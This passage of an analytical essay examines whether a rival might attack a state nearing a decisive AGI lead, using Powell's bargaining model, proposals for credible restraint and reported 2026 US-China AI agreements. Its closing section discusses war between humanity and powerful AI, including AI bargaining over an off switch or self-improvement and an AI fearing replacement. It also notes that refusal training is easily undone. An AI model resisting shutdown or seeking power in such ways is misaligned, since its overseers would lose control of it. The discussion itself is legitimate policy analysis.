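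A lead in AI takes time to become a military lead, because a new weapon has to be designed, tested and produced before soldiers can learn to use it. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might sometimes prove unworkable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a study of earlier general-purpose technologies by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who thought a quick conversion of AI into military dominance rather unlikely. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) says that a three-month lead in models can disappear if the other side is better at putting AI to military use. For a lead of months to be decisive, AI would have to speed up weapons production about as much as it speeds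 up programming.

### Would rivals see it coming?

A rival can act in time only if it recognises the danger before the lead is complete. It could probably learn a good deal about the leader's projects because, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, security at most AI companies is very lax. But it is easier for spies to report what a model does today than for anyone to predict how its successors will change the balance of power. Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence, so China might react too late if they are wrong.

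The argument works best if AI progress takes months or a few years, which is roughly what Delaney expects. If AI improved very suddenly, the rival would have no time to respond. If it improved more slowly, the rival could catch up or steal the leader's models, and there might be no decisive lead to prevent.

Even then, there may be no clear moment to act. Computing capacity and model quality grow by degrees, so the leader can keep each step too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. David Abecassis objects that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years, and that vague threats can also deter. American generals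 have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive.

That comparison is only partly convincing. A country knows when its power grid has gone down, but it may not know whether a rival's AI is doing research alone or with much human help. Poor information also doesn't necessarily make an attack less likely, because a state that can't see what its rival is doing may attack on suspicion, as in Debs and Monteiro's account of hidden arming.

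### What an attack would achieve, and what it would cost

Data centres are easy to hit. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The damage disrupted financial and other online services across the region. But Iran was already at war, and neither host country has nuclear weapons, whereas a Chinese strike on data centres in the United States would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory.

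It is less clear that such a strike would stop the leader for long. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could, because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and rivals could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Delaney notes that the leader might respond by hardening its sites or spreading training across many of them, though this would take time and money. The leader would also keep most of its researchers and any copies of its models stored elsewhere. A single attack therefore seems more likely to delay the project than to end it.

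The rival would also have to attack before the lead became decisive, while the leader could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either country might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. If Fearon is right, a worried rival also has the safer option of protecting its deterrent by adding decoys and new ways to deliver its weapons.

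American analysts have also considered attacking first. CNAS recommends that officials rehearse when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The possible measures include strikes on Chinese data centres.

### What Powell's model implies

None of these writers works through the argument with Powell's model. The calculation below is original, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose both states are very patient and each has an even chance of winning a war today (p = 0.5). All values are shares of what is at stake.

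If war always destroys the same share d, the rival never attacks once d reaches one third. This is below Powell's general limit of one half because, with even odds today, the leader's chance of winning can rise by at most 50 points. A nuclear war would almost certainly destroy more than a third. It would also hurt the leader, even if the leader were sure to win. When d is 0.8, the leader could gain only 0.2 by fighting later, so the rival could keep 0.8 in peace and has no reason to attack.

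The result is very different if the lead would let its owner win a later war with certainty and without losses. The leader could then take everything, so the rival would gain nothing from peace after the current period. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rival would attack unless war destroyed more than 98 percent of the stakes. The result therefore depends most on whether AI would let the leader fight with few losses, which is why Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons is so important.

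In practice, the rival would be unsure. Let q be the probability it assigns to the lead being decisive, and suppose the odds of winning otherwise stay even. An attack is worth (1−d)/2 to the rival. Peace is worth nothing if the lead is decisive and (1+d)/2 if it is not. The rival therefore attacks when

q > 2d/(1+d).

| Share destroyed by war (d) | Value of attacking | Value of peace if the lead is not decisive | How sure the rival must be |
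|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 89% |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 97% |

A rival that expects a very destructive war will therefore wait unless it is nearly certain that the lead is decisive. But these thresholds assume that the rival makes the offers in bargaining and so keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If the leader makes the offers, peace is worth no more to the rival than war, even when the lead is not decisive, and a very patient rival would attack even if there were only a small chance that the lead was decisive. The calculation also treats life under the leader's dominance as no better than losing the war. A government that preferred submission to destruction would need to be surer that the lead was decisive before it attacked.

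The model also treats any attack as all-out war, whereas much of the debate is about sabotage. Sabotage is much more tempting than war, but only if it does lasting damage or buys useful time. Suppose d is 0.8 and sabotage would permanently end the lead but has a 25 percent chance of causing an all-out war. The rival would then prefer sabotage to waiting if it were more than 22 percent sure that the lead would be decisive. For war, the threshold is 89 percent. If sabotage worked only half the time, its threshold would rise to about 36 percent. If it merely delayed the lead, a patient rival would gain very little unless it used the time to catch up, protect its nuclear forces or negotiate.

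In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) developed a framework of the factors that affect the risk of preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They also judged war to be unlikely, though they thought a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI was more likely than a war to prevent one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. The risk is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, a decisive military advantage and lasting gains for whoever gets it first.

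Powell's model offers one reason why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be the more likely attacker. The state would lose its advantage once a second state had AGI, which would make it the declining state. Its AI might also have already made war less damaging for it. A rival that lets the leader build AGI first therefore has to consider that the leader may later attack the rival's own AI programme.

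## Promises of restraint by the state in the lead

The argument for a preventive attack would fail if the leading state could credibly promise restraint. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. They aren't sure that a decisive lead is possible, but they think a rival that feared one might attack anyway. They argue that restraint is in America's own interest because a war with a near-equal would do the United States great harm, even if it would probably win.

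They see two main difficulties with such promises. The first is that a penalty for breaking one may look large today but trivial later. Losing a trillion dollars would hurt the United States now, but it might mean little to a country whose economy AI had multiplied many times over. The second is that intentions change. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may become more ambitious once domination is easy. No government has ever held this much power, so a government's past conduct is a poor guide to what it would do with it.

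### Costly signals

A state can try to make a promise believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest sort costly signals into four kinds, which differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects it.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Effect on a later choice to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Makes attacking costlier |
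| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops | None |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a military base abroad | None |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps the promise | Assets deposited with a third party | Makes attacking costlier |

Sunk and installment costs can only reveal the leader's intentions to a rival, which doesn't help in Powell's model because the rival already knows them. Only tying hands and reducible costs change the leader's incentive to break its promise.

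Sunk costs don't even give the rival good evidence of the leader's intentions. Suppose an aggressive leader values domination at 10, a restrained leader values it at 0, and either would lose 3 in a preventive war. The restrained leader would spend up to 3 to prevent the war. The aggressive one would spend up to 13, because peace saves it the 3 and lets it gain the 10 later. Any amount the aggressive leader would refuse to spend is therefore more than the restrained leader would spend.

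Tying hands has a different weakness. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation.

### What the formal model shows

An appendix to the paper models this as a game. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival doesn't. The leader can promise restraint and accept a penalty m for breaking the promise. The rival then either attacks, in which case each side loses c, or waits. If it waits, the leader gains a decisive lead and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive leader would gain G by exploiting it, and the rival would lose L, where L is larger than c.

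Both types of leader keep the promise, and the rival waits, only if G ≤ m. In the example above, the penalty must be at least 10. The same condition holds for reducible costs. The promise works because the penalty would stop even an aggressive leader, so the rival can wait without learning which type it faces.

A promise can distinguish an aggressive leading state from a non-aggressive one only if the aggressive state would rather fight now than keep its word, for fear of leaving its lead unused. It might prefer to fight if it expected its rival to catch up. Even then, sunk and installment costs can't distinguish the two types.

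Patell and Guest then let intentions change. If a restrained leader may turn aggressive before it gains the lead, the rival waits only if the chance of this is at most c/L. If the rival would lose four times as much from domination as from war, it will tolerate a 25 percent chance. This limit matters only if the penalty, m, is too small to outweigh what later leaders would gain from aggression. Solving both difficulties therefore requires a penalty large enough to stop the most aggressive government that might hold the lead.

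### Removing the option to attack

A foreclosure guarantee would make an attack impossible or nearly impossible, rather than punish it. The leader might build only AI that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuses to design them no matter who asks. A rival that could be sure of this would have no reason to fear the lead.

Developers can't yet provide such a guarantee, because users keep finding ways around a model's refusals, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Rivals would also need proof that the leader had no secret systems elsewhere, which might require them to track much of its computing capacity. Even a system that refused all military work could make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons, or help to build a successor that did not refuse. Patell and Guest consider having each generation of AI pass its limits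 on to the next, but this could make mistakes in the AI's goals harder to correct, and someone could use the same method to lock in bad principles.

### Practical and speculative measures

Some weaker measures are possible now. The United States could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how their AI should behave. This would show what the government currently wants, but the government could later have the text changed, and models don't always follow it.

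Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, but much would depend on the wording. A 2014 bill that never became law covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. The rules on covert action also have gaps, which may let a president keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

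A third possibility is to give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI. This could reassure rivals about how the United States would control such weapons, but it could also lead them to think the weapons were nearly ready.

The more speculative measures would bind the leader more tightly. In one, the United States would keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Because the chips would stay there indefinitely, the United States could not wait to get them back before attacking. But it might be able to overpower the host and the rival at the same time, and the number of chips that American voters would agree to place abroad might be too small to deter it from breaking its promise.

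Another proposal is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after its sensors detect an attack. Rivals would have to check that these weapons made up most of the arsenal and that nobody had removed the locks that keep them from firing first. Each side would also have reason to look for ways to fool the sensors. A weapon that shuts down when it enters a rival's territory would be simpler, since it only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

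### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that full reassurance would be very hard if rivals were sure that the United States would gain a decisive lead and would want to misuse it. They think real rivals would doubt both points and might also expect to catch up eventually. Several modest measures together could then reduce their fear enough to prevent an attack.

The appendix does not include doubt about whether the lead will be decisive, but it is easy to add. Let q again be the chance that the lead is decisive, and a the chance that the leader would exploit a decisive lead. The rival expects to lose qaL by waiting and c by attacking, so it waits if qa is at most c/L. Suppose q is 50 percent, a is 60 percent, and the rival would lose a quarter as much from war as from domination. Then qa is 30 percent, above the limit of 25 percent, so the rival attacks. If the leader's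 measures reduce a to 40 percent, qa falls to 20 percent and the rival waits, even though it still sees a 40 percent chance that the leader would exploit a decisive lead.

This supports their conclusion for war, but sabotage is harder to prevent. If a cyberattack could end the threat for good and the rival would lose only 5 percent as much from launching it as from being dominated, *a* would have to fall to 10 percent to prevent the attack. Partial reassurance therefore helps most against all-out war, which rivals already have strong reasons to avoid.

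Elaborate promises about a decisive lead could also backfire, because they may convince rivals that the leader expects to have one. If the measures that cut a to 40 percent also raised q to 70 percent, the danger would be 28 percent and the rival would still attack. Patell and Guest notice this risk in their proposal on secret weapons programmes, but they think the benefits probably outweigh it, because new oversight rules would be only weak evidence that a decisive lead was coming.

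### Other ways to prevent an attack

In Powell's model, war follows when the shift in power is larger than what the two states would save by not fighting, and the rising state can't commit to not exploiting its new power. Promises of restraint address only the problem of commitment, not the size of the shift.

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND describes three ways to avert an attack on AI projects. A state can protect its projects by hiding, hardening or duplicating them. In Powell's terms, this makes the shift in power smaller, because a rival whose attack would probably fail today has less to lose by waiting. But protection is expensive, and a rival can look for whatever the state leaves exposed.

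A state can also threaten to retaliate, which makes war less attractive to an attacker. The threat works best against large, obvious attacks. A rival that expects to keep its sabotage secret has less reason to fear retaliation.

Mueller's remaining option is to reassure and reward the rival, for example by sharing technology for as long as the rival behaves well. This affects the ability to commit and also makes peace more valuable. Reassurance can conflict with protection, since some forms of it require the leader to leave its data centres open to attack, as in the sabotage scheme of Hendrycks and his co-authors.

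Mueller also argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can really do, and therefore advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military value of AGI, so that its rivals expect a smaller shift in power. But the American government has less influence on these beliefs than AI companies, which have reason to make bold claims to attract investors. Beliefs could also make an attack less likely, since China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first if China expected to be better at using the technology.

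Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. In Powell's model, this promise is no more credible than the leader's promise of restraint, because a declining state with reason to attack has the same reason to break its word. Mazarr accepts that promises would not be enough and relies more on making society resilient and keeping up with the other side's AI, the second of which limits the size of the shift in power.

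Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. That would slow the shift in power, but the strategy itself would not bring it about. Krainin showed that slow shifts can still cause war if they add up, and Mazarr admits that a single sharp threshold could change the situation.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. Their strategy does not depend on how fast AI develops. If it worked, a lead in AI would change the odds of winning a war by less, so the shift in power would be smaller without anyone having to trust a promise of restraint.

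An agreement not to build superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman prefer to a race, would prevent the shift in power altogether. But it would have its own commitment problem, since a state that cheated in secret might gain the lead that the others had given up. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, think AI is poorly suited to arms control because military and civilian AI look much the same, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose military and commercial secrets. A limit on the largest training runs might be easier to check, because inspectors would not need to know what the AI was for.

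### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. According to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the dialogue's purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits".

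The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

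None of this binds either country to restraint, because the announced terms do not limit what AI the two may build, let either inspect the other or set a penalty for breaking a promise. Keeping humans involved in military decisions would not stop a human from ordering an attack. The dialogue and the channel could still prevent an attack that began with a misunderstanding. Patell and Guest also think regular talks can give rivals new evidence about a government's intentions and provide a place to negotiate stronger commitments.

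### Conflict between people and AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the power-shift argument to people and AI. He considers AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with ours. If these systems keep improving, people are the declining side and can't count on a bargain with them to last.

Some bargains would themselves shift power, for example by weakening an AI that accepted an off switch or strengthening one that won the right to improve itself. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving AI, which would reduce the speed and size of the shift in power.

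The comparison with states is weak in several places. States can often keep a war limited because both sides recognise the same boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. AI systems might have no territory, cities or civilians that people could offer to spare in return for their own safety. Goldstein concludes that a war with AI would be harder to limit, and suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. Goldstein also accepts that the bargaining model does not apply to AI far stronger than humanity, just as people don't bargain with ants.

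AI systems also differ from rival states because people build them and decide how to train them and whether to run them. As long as people keep that control, they can stop the shift in power without a war, though competition between companies and countries makes this difficult. It is also unclear whether AI systems would form a single rising side. An AI system might not value what its successors could gain, and it might fear being replaced by them.
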